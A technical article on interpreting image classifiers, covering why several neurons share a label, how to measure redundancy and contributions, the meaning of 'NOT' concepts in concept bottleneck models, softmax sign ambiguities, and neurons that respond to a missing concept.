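The simplest explanation is that the neurons are duplicates, active on the same images to the same degree and with the same effect. Drop-out, a common training technique, can encourage duplicates because it sets random activations to zero, so a network with a spare copy of an important neuron makes fewer mistakes. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that drop-out made the neurons of VGG-13 more alike but had little effect on two ResNets. Larger networks such as ResNet-101 also had more neurons that resembled one another.

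Neurons can also respond to different parts or views of one thing. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) examines the neurons that best predicted a single volleyball concept. These could all easily get the label "volleyball" from a short word list, but one responded to the edges of the net and to balls high in the air, another to athletes in indoor gyms, especially their legs, and a third to close-ups of nets with hands or arms.

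A list of labels that is too coarse gives the same label to neurons that detect different kinds of thing. Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred neurons related to "dog" in an extensively trained ResNet-50. These need not be duplicates, since ImageNet has 118 dog classes and this network had learned specific fur textures. A less thoroughly trained ResNet-50 had a more general mop-like concept, which it used for both mops and the Komondor, a dog whose coat looks like a mop.

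In other cases the label is incomplete. A polysemantic neuron that responds to fish and to something unrelated may be labelled "fish" because fish dominate the images that activate it most strongly. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) trained simple classifiers to recognize concepts from the neurons of VGG-19. Their "bird" classifier also responded to car wheels, because birds and cars shared some of the neurons.

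Finally, the label may be wrong, like "cat" for the neuron that responds to cartons. If many pictures of fish show an angler holding the catch, a neuron that responds to hands could get the label "fish".

### Similar meaning and similar function

SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, measures how alike a set of neurons are. For each neuron it collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part and averages their vectors from a model like CLIP. The cosine similarity of two such averages says how alike the neurons are in meaning. The redundancy of m neurons is

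redundancy = (1/m) × sum over neurons of (similarity to the most similar other neuron)

Suppose that three "fish" neurons A, B and C have similarities of 0.9 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C. The closest match is 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C, so the redundancy is their average, 0.7. Because the formula uses only each neuron's closest match, four copies of one neuron would score 1, and so would two unrelated pairs of identical neurons.

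The computed similarities agree fairly well with human judgement, with correlations above 0.74 in studies of more than 200 crowdworkers. But neurons with similar meanings can have different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a zebra's stripes and a striped boarfish's, which look alike but could play very different roles in a network that has to tell the two animals apart. The redundancy formula would still rate neurons for the two kinds of stripe as similar because, like label scores, it ignores class weights.

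Neurons with different meanings can also have similar functions. A "fish" neuron and a "fishing net" neuron might both raise the tench logit and almost no other. Grouping neurons by the visual features they respond to, as *NeurFlow* (2025) does with a network's most important neurons, would put these two in different groups.

### Telling the reasons apart

The obvious way to test whether "fish" neurons are duplicates is to check whether their activations rise and fall together, but the result depends on which images are used. Most ImageNet pictures contain no fish, and all the "fish" neurons may be close to zero on those. A neuron for tench and a neuron for sharks could therefore be correlated over the whole dataset simply because both respond to fish. A correlation calculated only on pictures of fish is more informative, because duplicates should still be correlated there and neurons for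 different species should not.

Overlapping regions are weaker evidence, both because the grids are coarse and because different neurons can lead to the same region. WWW produces one heat map for the picture and another for the predicted class in general. In Ahn and colleagues' tench example, the two heat maps were very similar even though the lists of important neurons differed. Neuron 1480 was third for the picture but absent from the top three for the class. Running separate crops of the head and tail through the network would show more than comparing maps of the whole fish.

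Class weights are more direct evidence of a neuron's function, because the correlation between two neurons' weights across ResNet-50's 1,000 classes shows whether they support the same classes. Two neurons that each have equal weights for every kind of fish probably have the same function. But "fish" is too coarse a label for either neuron if one has a larger weight for tench than for goldfish and the reverse is true of the other.

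To measure how polysemantic a neuron is, SemanticLens divides the images that activate it most strongly into two clusters. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clusters' combined vectors, so a neuron whose clusters show fish and car wheels should score higher than one with two clusters of fish. This method can detect a second concept only if it appears among those images.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested directly for labelling errors by having an image generator remove the labelled object from a picture and leave the rest unchanged. Removing the volcano reduced a "volcano" neuron's activation almost to zero, and removing the train did the same to a "steam train" neuron. If a "fish" neuron stayed active after the fish was removed, its label would be wrong. However, the generator sometimes leaves traces of the object or adds flaws to the image. The test also can't distinguish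 a "fish" neuron from a "fin" neuron, because removing the fish removes its fins.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. Real neurons will often fit more than one row.

| Reason for the repeated label | Activations on fish pictures | Class weights | Most telling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True duplicates | Rise and fall together | Nearly the same | All the other tests find no difference |
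| Different parts or views | Partly related | Often similar for fish | Crops activate one neuron but not another |
| Word list too coarse | Differ between species | Differ between species | A longer list gives different labels |
| Polysemantic neuron | May be closely related | Also large for unrelated classes | Strong activation without a fish |
| Labelling error | May be related by coincidence | No clear link to fish | Activation persists without the fish |

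### Removing two neurons at once

None of these tests shows whether one "fish" neuron can compensate for the loss of another. Testing this requires joint ablation, in which a researcher removes each neuron separately, then removes both, and compares the effects.

In an example with invented numbers, two "fish" neurons in an earlier layer, A and B, have activations of 2.0 and 1.9. Later layers use only the larger activation, which a network with ReLUs can calculate as B + ReLU(A − B). They multiply it by 2 and add 1.0 from a "water" neuron and 0.5 from a "hands" neuron, so the tench logit is 2 × 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 5.5.

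Removing A lowers the logit only to 5.3, because B compensates. Removing B alone changes nothing. Removing both lowers it to 1.5, a loss of 4.0. The rank of "fish" therefore depends on how importance is measured.

| Neuron | Loss when removed alone | Activation × gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish A | 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| fish B | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| water | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| hands | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

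A list based on removing one neuron at a time would put "water" first and "hands" second. A reader would conclude that the network recognizes tench mainly from their surroundings, although the fish accounts for 4.0 of the 5.5. WWW's formula gives all the credit to neuron A. If neuron B's activation rose from 1.9 to 2.1, all the credit would move to B, even though the picture had hardly changed.

The Shapley value divides the credit almost equally. A adds 4.0 when it comes before B in the order and 0.2 when it comes after, for an average of 2.1. B adds 3.8 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for an average of 1.9. Wang and colleagues chose Shapley values for a similar reason. They point out that a classifier's weights fairly measure importance only if the neurons are independent, which they generally are not.

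The opposite pattern is also possible. Ghorbani and Zou mention a case in which a model performs well with both of two neurons or with neither, but badly with only one. Removing either neuron alone would look very harmful, even though removing both would do no damage.

A large joint effect doesn't prove that two neurons represent the same concept, because a neuron for fishing nets could also stand in for a "fish" neuron. The comparison also needs a control, such as pairs of neurons with different labels but similar activations, because removing any two active neurons may disturb the network. ResNet-50's last hidden layer has about 2.1 million pairs, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. Shared labels are a sensible place to start, as with the "skyscraper" neurons in the scene classifier.

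Removing two final-layer neurons always changes a logit by the sum of their contributions, so one neuron cannot mask the effect of removing the other on that logit. It can still mask the effect on the predicted class. Suppose that "tench" leads the next class by 2.0, and two "fish" neurons each add 1.5 to the tench logit and nothing to the other class's logit. Removing either neuron leaves "tench" ahead by 0.5, but removing both puts it behind by 1.0. If we removed one neuron at a time and recorded only whether the prediction changed, we would conclude that neither neuron is important.

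### "Fish" on both sides of the list

The same label can have a positive contribution in one line and a negative one in another. The following example uses invented numbers for another tench picture and three final-layer neurons, all labelled "fish".

| What the neuron responds to | Activation | Weight for "tench" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick-bodied green fish | 2.5 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Fins | 1.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
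| Aquarium fish | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The printed list would show "fish" twice in favour of tench and once against. The entries are consistent, because the third neuron responds to a different kind of fish. Better labels would make that difference clear. WWW's list would show 2.0, 0.9 and 0.7 without their signs, so readers couldn't tell that one of the "fish" neurons counts against tench.

Even exact duplicates can have contributions with opposite signs. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activation, 2.0 in this picture, and weights of +3.0 and −2.6. They contribute +6.0 and −5.2. Only the total of +0.8 is meaningful, because weights of +0.2 each would give the same logit for every picture, with contributions of +0.4 and +0.4. Training usually penalizes large weights, which discourages large opposing weights for exact duplicates. They are more likely for near-duplicates, because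 a large positive weight on one and a large negative weight on the other let the network use the small difference between them.

After centring, which subtracts each neuron's average activation, two "fish" neurons with the same positive weight can also make contributions of opposite sign if one is above its average and the other below.

### When to add the contributions

Adding neurons' contributions to a final-layer logit is always arithmetically correct. The three neurons in the table above together raised the tench logit by 2.2 relative to zero activation, whereas adding WWW's unsigned values would give 3.6. The sum must use the same baseline for every neuron, keep the signs and include neurons that have the label but are missing from the printed list.

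The total of 2.2 is the contribution of "fish" if all three neurons respond to fish, even to different parts or species. If one of them responds to hands instead, the total mixes two concepts. If one is polysemantic, whether the total measures only "fish" can change from picture to picture. Even when the labels are right, printing +2.9 and −0.7 next to the total helps, because the net figure, like a "Sum of other concepts" line, can hide large effects that cancel out.

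In earlier layers, effects measured by removing one neuron at a time should not be added. In the example with A and B, these effects add up to 0.2, while the effect of removing both is 4.0. Joint ablation measures the group's effect directly. The Shapley values of A and B do add up to 4.0, but only because the pair doesn't interact with any other neuron. If the "water" neuron could also compensate for a removed "fish" neuron, it would receive part of the credit for that overlap, and the Shapley values of A and B would no longer add up to the effect of removing both.

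## Negative and "NOT" concepts in a bird classifier's explanations

In a concept bottleneck model, every neuron in the last hidden layer is named before training starts, and its contribution to a class score is exactly its activation multiplied by its weight for that class. The signs of these contributions are still easy to misread, partly because many of these models print reasons such as "NOT a rosy breast". The Label-free CBM, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, often prints such reasons, and newer models still calculate contributions in the same way.

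### From a bird picture to a signed contribution

One version of the model classifies the 200 bird species in CUB. To get its concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model, which features matter most for recognizing each species. They deleted concepts that were too long, too similar to a species name or another concept, or too hard to detect, which left 211. They then trained each neuron's activations to rise and fall with CLIP's similarity between the picture and the concept's name, without anyone labeling the concepts in the pictures.

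A final layer turns the 211 activations into species scores. Its training penalizes weights so heavily that each species keeps only 25 to 35 of them, and the rest are zero. The model first puts all the neurons on a common scale:

scaled activation = (activation − average over the training images) / standard deviation over the training images

contribution = weight for the class × scaled activation

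Since both factors can be positive or negative, there are four possible combinations. The numbers here are invented.

| Weight | Scaled activation | Contribution | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | +2.0 | +1.2 | More than usual of a concept that supports the class |
| −0.6 | −2.0 | +1.2 | Less than usual of a concept that counts against the class |
| −0.6 | +2.0 | −1.2 | More than usual of a concept that counts against the class |
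| +0.6 | −2.0 | −1.2 | Less than usual of a concept that supports the class |

The model prints "NOT" whenever the scaled activation is negative, regardless of the sign of the contribution. In one example, it correctly classified a picture of a red-headed woodpecker. "A red head" contributed most, and "NOT a rosy breast" also raised the score. The second contribution makes sense if a rosy breast has a negative weight for this woodpecker, perhaps because it is evidence for another species, such as the rose-breasted grosbeak.

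Oikarinen and colleagues also use "NOT" in a second sense. Their diagrams of a whole class, such as "lemon" or "orange", put "NOT" before every concept with a negative weight, whereas their lists for single pictures use it to describe the neuron's activation. A woodpecker class diagram would therefore show "NOT a rosy breast", but if one woodpecker picture strongly activated the "rosy breast" neuron, the list for that picture would show "a rosy breast" with a negative contribution.

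### Below average does not mean absent

A negative scaled activation means only that the neuron's activation is below its average, although *VLG-CBM* says it indicates that the concept does not appear in the image. Suppose the "rosy breast" neuron has an average activation of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.2, and an activation of 0.5 for one picture. The scaled activation is (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.2 = −0.5. With a weight of −0.8, the model adds 0.4 to the class score and prints "NOT a rosy breast". But if pictures without a rosy breast typically give 0.2, an activation of 0.5 suggests that the breast is rosy, only less so than average.

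The opposite mistake can also occur. A rare concept might have an average activation of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A picture with an activation of 0.1 then has a scaled activation of +0.5, so the concept is listed as if it were present, although 0.1 may be far too low to indicate that.

The average also depends on the collection of images. In a dataset of only birds, nearly every picture shows a beak, so the average for "a beak" is high. A bird that faces away from the camera or has a small beak could therefore get "NOT a beak". If the collection also held thousands of pictures of furniture, the small beak would be above average and the "NOT" would disappear. The prediction need not change, because the final layer's bias can offset any change in the average. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) used the same property to build two networks that make identical predictions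 from shifted inputs, and then compared their explanations.

Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model misclassified a picture of a strainer as a poke bonnet, with a scaled activation of 2.70 for "a hat". They corrected the prediction by setting that activation to 0. However, a scaled activation of 0 represents an average picture rather than one without a hat. The difference is small for hats, because few ImageNet pictures contain them, but it would be large for beaks in a bird dataset.

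A more careful list would use "less rosy breast than average" instead of "NOT a rosy breast", or give the raw activation beside a cut-off checked against pictures with and without the concept. Finding out whether the network uses the absence of a colour requires causal tests that add or remove the colour. *What is Missing?* (2026) shows that a neuron can be built to respond to an absence.

### Why "NOT" became rare

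*VLG-CBM* counted the "NOT" concepts among the five that contributed most to each prediction on CUB pictures, 28,950 entries for each model. The Label-free CBM had 6,687 (23.10%), an average of more than one per picture. The VLG-CBM model had 162 (0.56%), or about one for every 36 pictures.

VLG-CBM learns its concepts from the results of Grounding DINO instead of the CLIP similarity scores that the other model uses. Grounding DINO is a program that searches a picture for anything described in words and draws a box around it. Each neuron is trained to predict whether the program found its concept. Some training pictures are cropped to a single box and labeled with only that box's concept. Compared with CUB's human annotations, Grounding DINO found about 97% of the concepts that were present, but about 28% of its detections were wrong.

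The program also searches each picture only for concepts on the list for that picture's species. A concept listed for four species can therefore never count as present in the other 196, even if one of those birds has it. This probably makes most concepts rare in the training data, and rarity alone reduces the size of "NOT" contributions. For a neuron that gives 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and a concept found in a share p of the images, the scaled activations are

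present: √((1 − p) / p)

absent: −√(p / (1 − p))

| Share of images with the concept | Scaled activation if present | Scaled activation if absent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 10% | +3.0 | −0.33 |
| 2% | +7.0 | −0.14 |

If a concept is present in 2% of pictures, its absence has one-fiftieth of the effect of its presence, so a "NOT" entry would rarely reach the top five. Any neuron that is low for most pictures and high for a few should show the same imbalance, even though real activations are not exactly 0 or 1.

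The Label-free CBM's training has nearly the opposite effect. It scales the neuron's activations and CLIP's similarities, cubes both and then compares them. Oikarinen and colleagues cubed the values to give strong activations more influence. But cubing a negative number leaves it negative, so values far below the average gain influence as well as those far above it. The neurons therefore learn strongly negative activations for some pictures, which produce large "NOT" contributions.

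VLG-CBM also has a stricter limit on the final layer, with an average of five nonzero weights per species. That limit alone doesn't get rid of "NOT" entries. *VLG-CBM* applied the same limit to the Label-free CBM, and for one bird, four of the top five reasons were "NOT" concepts both before and after. For another bird, "NOT a red crest on the head" disappeared. These are only examples, but they suggest that changing how the neurons learn their concepts mattered more than the limit.

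A "NOT" entry also means little if the neuron's activation doesn't track its concept. As a control, *VLG-CBM* tested a bottleneck layer of 512 random, untrained neurons. With five weights per species, it classified 68.9% of CUB pictures correctly, compared with 53.5% for the Label-free CBM under the same limit. This is possible because the backbone, the network that supplies the features, had already learned to tell the species apart, and even random mixtures of its features preserve much of that information. For a random neuron, "concept" and "NOT concept" are interchangeable, because reversing the signs of both its activation and its weights leaves every contribution the same. About half of the top entries in such a model should therefore be meaningless "NOT" concepts. A model's accuracy is thus poor evidence that its explanations are correct.

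### What happens to the unlisted concepts

With 25 to 35 weights per species, a list of five contributions leaves many out. In the example with four "NOT" entries, the Label-free CBM's top five contributions add up to 7.10 and the unlisted ones to 4.22, or 37% of the total. Under the stricter limit, the top five add up to 4.60 and the unlisted ones to 0.00, because hardly any other concept still has a weight for that species.

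The concepts that a short list leaves out can decide the prediction. *VLG-CBM* reports that keeping only the five largest weights for each species and setting the others to zero changed 49.21% of the Label-free CBM's predictions on CUB, but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's. The small change for VLG-CBM is largely expected, since it averages five weights per species and has little left to remove. The result for the Label-free CBM is indirect evidence that short lists can omit important concepts, because the test kept the five largest weights for a species rather than the five largest contributions for a picture.

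The limit reduced the Label-free CBM's accuracy from 74.3% to 53.5%. VLG-CBM reached 75.8% with five weights per species, less than one percentage point below the ordinary network. So a classifier can use a short list of concepts without losing much accuracy if it learns them well.

Limiting each species to a fixed number of weights is stricter than a reader needs, because a species may look different from one picture to the next. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) instead limits the average number of concepts needed to explain a prediction at a chosen level of coverage. This lets the model use concepts that matter in only a few pictures. The paper's CUB model needs about five concepts per prediction at 95% coverage but has 271 with nonzero weights, compared with 253 when the limit is five weights per species. The listed concepts don't account for a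 small part of each prediction, which the list should still show as a remainder.

### The indigo bunting and the colour yellow

Concepts without a "NOT" can also have negative contributions. When ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, "yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". Kuroki and Yamasaki took the concepts for this example from a set of 85 animal attributes. The contributions almost certainly describe that one picture, because the method masks channels for a given picture and records how its score changes. The figure's caption refers to "images", but the plural probably covers the original picture and the copy with its yellow patches masked. Yellow may therefore not count against indigo buntings in general.

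Hiding any part of a bird can change a close decision, so the corrected prediction after masking would be stronger evidence if it were compared with a control, such as masking patches of the same size elsewhere.

It is less clear whether "yellow" counted against the bunting or for the goldfinch. Kuroki and Yamasaki measure contributions by the change in probability, and a class's probability depends on all the logits. Suppose the logits are 3.0 for "indigo bunting" and 4.0 for "goldfinch", and no other class matters. The bunting's probability is then 27%. If masking "yellow" lowers the goldfinch logit to 2.0 and leaves the bunting logit at 3.0, the bunting's probability rises to 73%. "Yellow" therefore has a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting" without affecting the bunting logit.

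Yellow could even have raised the bunting logit. If masking it lowered the bunting logit from 3.0 to 2.5 and the goldfinch logit from 4.0 to 2.0, the bunting's probability would still rise, to 62%. A list based on logits would then correctly show "yellow" as a reason for "indigo bunting", while a list based on probabilities would correctly show it as a reason against.

### The same probabilities with the opposite sign

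The disagreement arises because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a neuron has activation a, adding the same constant d to its weight for every class changes every logit by d × a. The differences between logits stay the same, so the probabilities do too, for every picture. But the neuron's contribution to class A changes from w × a to (w + d) × a, where w is its original weight for that class, and the new contribution can be positive or negative depending on d.

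If a neuron has an activation of 1 and weights of 2 for class A and 3 for class B, it adds 2 to A's logit and looks like a reason for A. But it also adds 3 to B's logit, so overall it favours B. If the two classes' logits were otherwise equal, the neuron would lower A's probability from 50% to 27%.

| Weights | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | B's gain over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | +2.0 | +3.0 | 1.0 |
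| After subtracting 2.5 from both | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The two rows describe classifiers that always make identical predictions. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same flip in heat maps and calls it "sign collapse". A heat map that discards negative values would show the neuron's region for the first classifier and leave it blank for the second. The paper proposes basing the map on a separate set of outputs that score each class independently, without a softmax.

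The problem extends beyond one neuron's weights. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a real network so that every logit depends strongly on the activations in one corner of the last grid. The probabilities stay exactly the same, but heat maps calculated from the logits then tend to look the same for every class.

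A shift of this kind might also arise in ordinary training, without anyone altering the network on purpose. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) trained four bottleneck models on CUB with 112 concepts. They traced each prediction back to the concepts with a rule that, for a single linear layer, amounts to weight times activation. For a correctly classified Baltimore oriole, two of the models used only concepts predicted as present. In the other two, concepts predicted as absent contributed positively and those predicted as present contributed negatively. The same reversal often occurred on other pictures.

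Furby and colleagues concluded that those two models seemed to rely on missing concepts, but did not identify the cause. Another possible explanation is that a concept's weights are all lower by the same amount across species. Its contribution can then be negative in pictures that show it and positive in pictures that don't, provided that absent concepts have negative activations. This is at least possible in one of the two reversed models, which has no sigmoid to keep activations between 0 and 1. A simple test would be to subtract each concept's average weight over the 200 species and redraw the charts. If the reversal disappeared, the two models would not be relying on missing concepts any more than the others.

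### Comparing two classes

The shared constant disappears if the list explains why the model chose one class over another:

contribution to A's lead over B = (weight for A − weight for B) × scaled activation

In the example, this is (2 − 3) × 1 = −1, both before and after subtracting 2.5 from the weights. If the rival is instead class C, with a weight of 1, the same neuron contributes +1 to A's lead. A list of this kind therefore has to name the rival, which would usually be the class with the second-highest score or, after a mistake, the correct class. For the indigo bunting, the obvious rival is the goldfinch.

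A single number can also compare a class with all its rivals. It is the class's own weight minus the average weight over all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its probability. With probabilities of 27% for A and 73% for B, the average weight is 2.73, and the result for A is 2 − 2.73 = −0.73. This is the rate at which the logarithm of A's probability changes as the activation rises, so its sign correctly shows whether a small increase in activation raises or lowers A's probability. Likely rivals rightly affect the result most.

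Oikarinen and colleagues relied on differences between classes when they repaired their ImageNet model by hand. To change a wrong prediction of "cricket" to "grasshopper", they raised the weight of "a green color" for "grasshopper" and lowered it for "cricket" by the same amount. Five such repairs changed ten of 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct predictions wrong.

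Sparse weights deal with the constant in another way. Training the Label-free CBM mostly penalises the sum of the absolute weights. If a concept has weights of 2 and 3 for two species and 0 for the other 198, that sum is 5. Subtracting 2.5 from all 200 weights doesn't change the predictions but raises the sum to 496, so training would never produce that version. With 25 to 35 weights per species and 211 concepts, the average concept has a nonzero weight for only about 28 of the 200 species. A zero weight then marks the many species that the concept counts neither for nor against, and a positive weight means more support than those species get.

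That makes the sign meaningful, but it may still mislead when two species have close scores. The concept with weights of 2 and 3 supports species A against 198 others but favours B over A. A concept with a weight of zero for the predicted species can matter too. If "yellow" had a weight of 0 for "indigo bunting" and 3 for "goldfinch", the bunting's list would never mention it, although it might decide between the two birds. This happens easily because even when each species has nonzero weights for only a few concepts, those concepts differ between species. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* finds that in the Label-free CBM for CUB, an average of 211.9 of the 212 concepts affect the score of at least one species in any given picture.

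Even when two classes are compared, the scaled activation in the formula is still relative to the other baseline, the average over the training images. A different collection of images can therefore reverse the sign.

### Whether the concept comes from the right part of the bird

Everything so far assumes that the "red head" neuron responds to red heads. Furby and colleagues found that the evidence for most concepts was spread over the whole bird. In their 299-pixel-wide pictures, the strongest point was typically about 100 pixels from the part the concept named.

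EA-CBM, the bottleneck model that Yan and colleagues built, tries to correct this during training. It calculates contributions like the Label-free CBM, from scaled activations and class weights, but each neuron's activation is the average of a map that shows where the evidence for the concept lies. People have marked the relevant parts in the training pictures, and three extra objectives make use of the marks:

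1. The features inside a marked part must match the filter for that part's concept better than the filters for other concepts.
2. The concept's map must be positive inside the part and low outside it.
3. Blurring the part must lower the activation more than blurring other parts of the same object.

Once trained, the model takes only an image as input. Yan and colleagues tested it on 224×224-pixel images by drawing a 90×90-pixel window around the point where the evidence for each concept was strongest. On CUB, they counted a hit if the window contained the right body part.

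| Model | Hits on CUB |
|---|---|
| EA-CBM | 98.4% |
| Best of the twelve other bottleneck models | 56.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 34.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 22.4% |
| EA-CBM without the three objectives | 17.8% |

A window placed at random would contain a given point at most 16% of the time, so the last two results are poor. VLG-CBM's result is poor partly because any concept that a model left out counted as a miss. Still, a model with hardly any "NOT" entries can evidently base its remaining reasons on the wrong part of the bird. EA-CBM's score is generous in one respect, because the window covers a sixth of the picture and strong points that are only near the part count as hits.

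In a modern network, the features at one position can contain information from elsewhere, so a map in the right place doesn't prove that the activation depends on that place. Yan and colleagues therefore also removed the part from the picture and compared the drop in activation with the drop after removing areas of similar size elsewhere on the same bird. With all three objectives, removing the right part caused the larger drop in 96.1% of cases. Without the blurring objective, this fell to 66.6%, compared with about 50% by chance. The window test still gave 98.2% without that objective, so the maps alone would not have revealed the difference.

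A neuron that relies on the right part of the bird can also still misidentify what is there. For example, the neuron for a striped belly may depend on the belly and still often be wrong about the stripes. EA-CBM scored only 32.1 out of 100 on CUB on a standard measure of how well the activations rank pictures with a concept above pictures without it, and this was the best result of any bottleneck model in the comparison.

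Both region tests use only concepts that are present and visible. An absent rosy breast has no region to mark, so the results don't cover "NOT" entries. The tests also measure the neuron's activation, not its effect on the class. If removing the breast lowers the scaled activation of "rosy breast" by 1, and its weight for a species is −0.8, that concept's contribution to the species' logit rises by 0.8. But removing the breast also changes the activations of other neurons, so the logit may rise by less or even fall. Yan and colleagues did not report the change in class scores, which would have tested the signs directly.

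## Neurons that respond to a missing concept

Some neurons become more active when a concept is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence in *What is Missing?*. Such a neuron can raise a class score because of something that isn't in the picture, even though its label names something that is in the picture. This differs from a bottleneck model's "NOT a rosy breast", which means only that the neuron for rosy breasts is less active than usual.

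By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given picture if adding the concept, and changing nothing else, lowers the neuron's activation:

activation (picture with the concept) < activation (same picture without it)

The definition is causal, so a neuron that tends to be less active on pictures of fish does not automatically qualify. Something else in those pictures, such as water, may cause the drop. The definition is also very broad, because it sets no minimum for the drop and does not require the drop to help the network classify anything.

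### How a network can build one

Two parts are enough to build such a neuron: a negative connection from a neuron that detects the concept, and a positive source that keeps the new neuron active when the concept is missing. For example, a neuron could compute

activation = ReLU(bird − 1.5 × rosy breast)

With invented activations for the two earlier neurons, it gives these results:

| Picture | "Bird" | "Rosy breast" | New neuron |
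|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Rose-breasted grosbeak | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron detects a bird without a rosy breast. A chair has no rosy breast either, but the neuron stays at zero because nothing in the image activates it. A program that labels neurons from the images that activate them most strongly would probably label this one "bird", because its images would show many kinds of bird.

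The positive input can also come from the neuron's bias or an average over the previous layer. If a bias of 2.0 replaced the "bird" neuron, the chair would activate the new neuron as strongly as the woodpecker does.

Some neurons in trained networks respond to the absence of a concept. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes a group of black-and-white detectors in InceptionV1, an early convolutional network, that consist mostly of negative weights on colour features. The label "black and white" refers to the absence of colour, even though it sounds like an ordinary label.

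Hesse and colleagues took the idea partly from biology. In a standard model of how flies see motion, a neuron subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, so it responds strongly only when there is no leftward motion. This helps the fly distinguish sideways movement from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once.

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding in monkeys. They trained networks to predict the responses of several hundred neurons in two visual areas of the brain, then used the networks to rank 1.2 million pictures for each neuron. Many neurons were excited by one kind of picture and suppressed below their resting rate by another. This pattern appeared in neurons that fire noticeably at rest. A neuron that is almost silent at rest can't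 reduce its firing much, similar to an artificial neuron without a positive source.

### The missing green pixel

Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network on 32 by 32 pixel images to show why common tools miss encoded absences. Every image had 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or both. Images in class 1 also had one green pixel, which images in class 2 lacked.

The hidden layer had two channels. One learned to respond to green, the other to red and blue. The class 2 score took this form:

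class 2 = (weight × red and blue) − (another weight × green)

On pictures without a green pixel, the score averaged 0.22. Adding a green pixel lowered it to −0.11. The red and blue pixels don't help distinguish the classes, but the network has no biases, so the positive score has to come from them.

The patches that activated the class 2 output most strongly contained red or blue pixels and no green, because any green would have lowered the score. Ordinary attribution divides a class's score among the parts of a picture. It could not show that the absence of green mattered, because a class 2 picture has no green pixels to receive a share. When Hesse and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, it highlighted only the red and blue pixels. A list of contributions would likewise show "red or blue" as the only reason for class 2, with the "green" neuron contributing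 zero.

They also tried an older method that swaps patches between two pictures until the prediction changes. It found the green pixel, but a swap can't show whether the network uses the presence of green as evidence for class 1, its absence as evidence for class 2, or both.

Training did not always succeed, so the example uses the best network from five runs. The example shows that training can produce an encoded absence, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens.

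### Searching for what lowers the activation

The simplest remedy is to look for the inputs that activate a neuron least, either by generating an image through optimization or by searching a dataset. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had already mentioned that optimization can produce "a very negative example". The search must use the neuron's value before the ReLU, because the ReLU sets all negative values to zero. For the class 2 output, the least activating patch contained the green pixel.

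The other remedy, non-target attribution, is to calculate a class's attributions on pictures of other classes. When Hesse and colleagues divided the class 2 score among the pixels of a class 1 picture, the green pixel received a negative share.

The same check on the class 1 output gave negative shares to red and blue pixels, although those pixels carry no information about the class. By the definition, the class 1 output encodes their absence, so an output can encode a concept's absence even when that absence is not a useful reason for a prediction.

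Non-target attribution takes a lot of computation, because a classifier with 1,000 classes needs up to 1,000 attribution maps per picture instead of one. To reduce this work on ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found the ten least activating patches for each channel and used only the pictures that contained them. Negative attribution averaged 178 in these pictures, compared with 112 in random ones. The shortcut finds more suppression than random selection, but random pictures still show almost two-thirds as much, and some of that is probably noise.

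Attributions for a single class also depend on any constant that the network adds to every logit, even though this constant does not change its predictions. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) removes the constant from heat maps by comparing two classes. However, a negative region in such a map may support the rival class instead of suppressing the class of interest, so the region alone is not evidence that the network encodes the absence of a concept.

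Other methods delete negative evidence on purpose. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) subtracts the average score over all classes and then sets negative values to zero. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the dog no longer counts as evidence against "cat". This change improved the method's localization and sparseness scores, so those scores favour maps that leave out suppression.

### Pasting patches into photographs

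Hesse and colleagues then tested three ImageNet classifiers. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier's output, they did the following:

1. Find the 100 validation images that activate it most and record the average activation.
2. Search the validation images for the 48 by 48 pixel patches that activate it least and most.
3. Paste a patch into a random corner of each of the 100 images and measure the average activation again.
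4. Repeat with random patches, to see how much any pasted square disturbs the network.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

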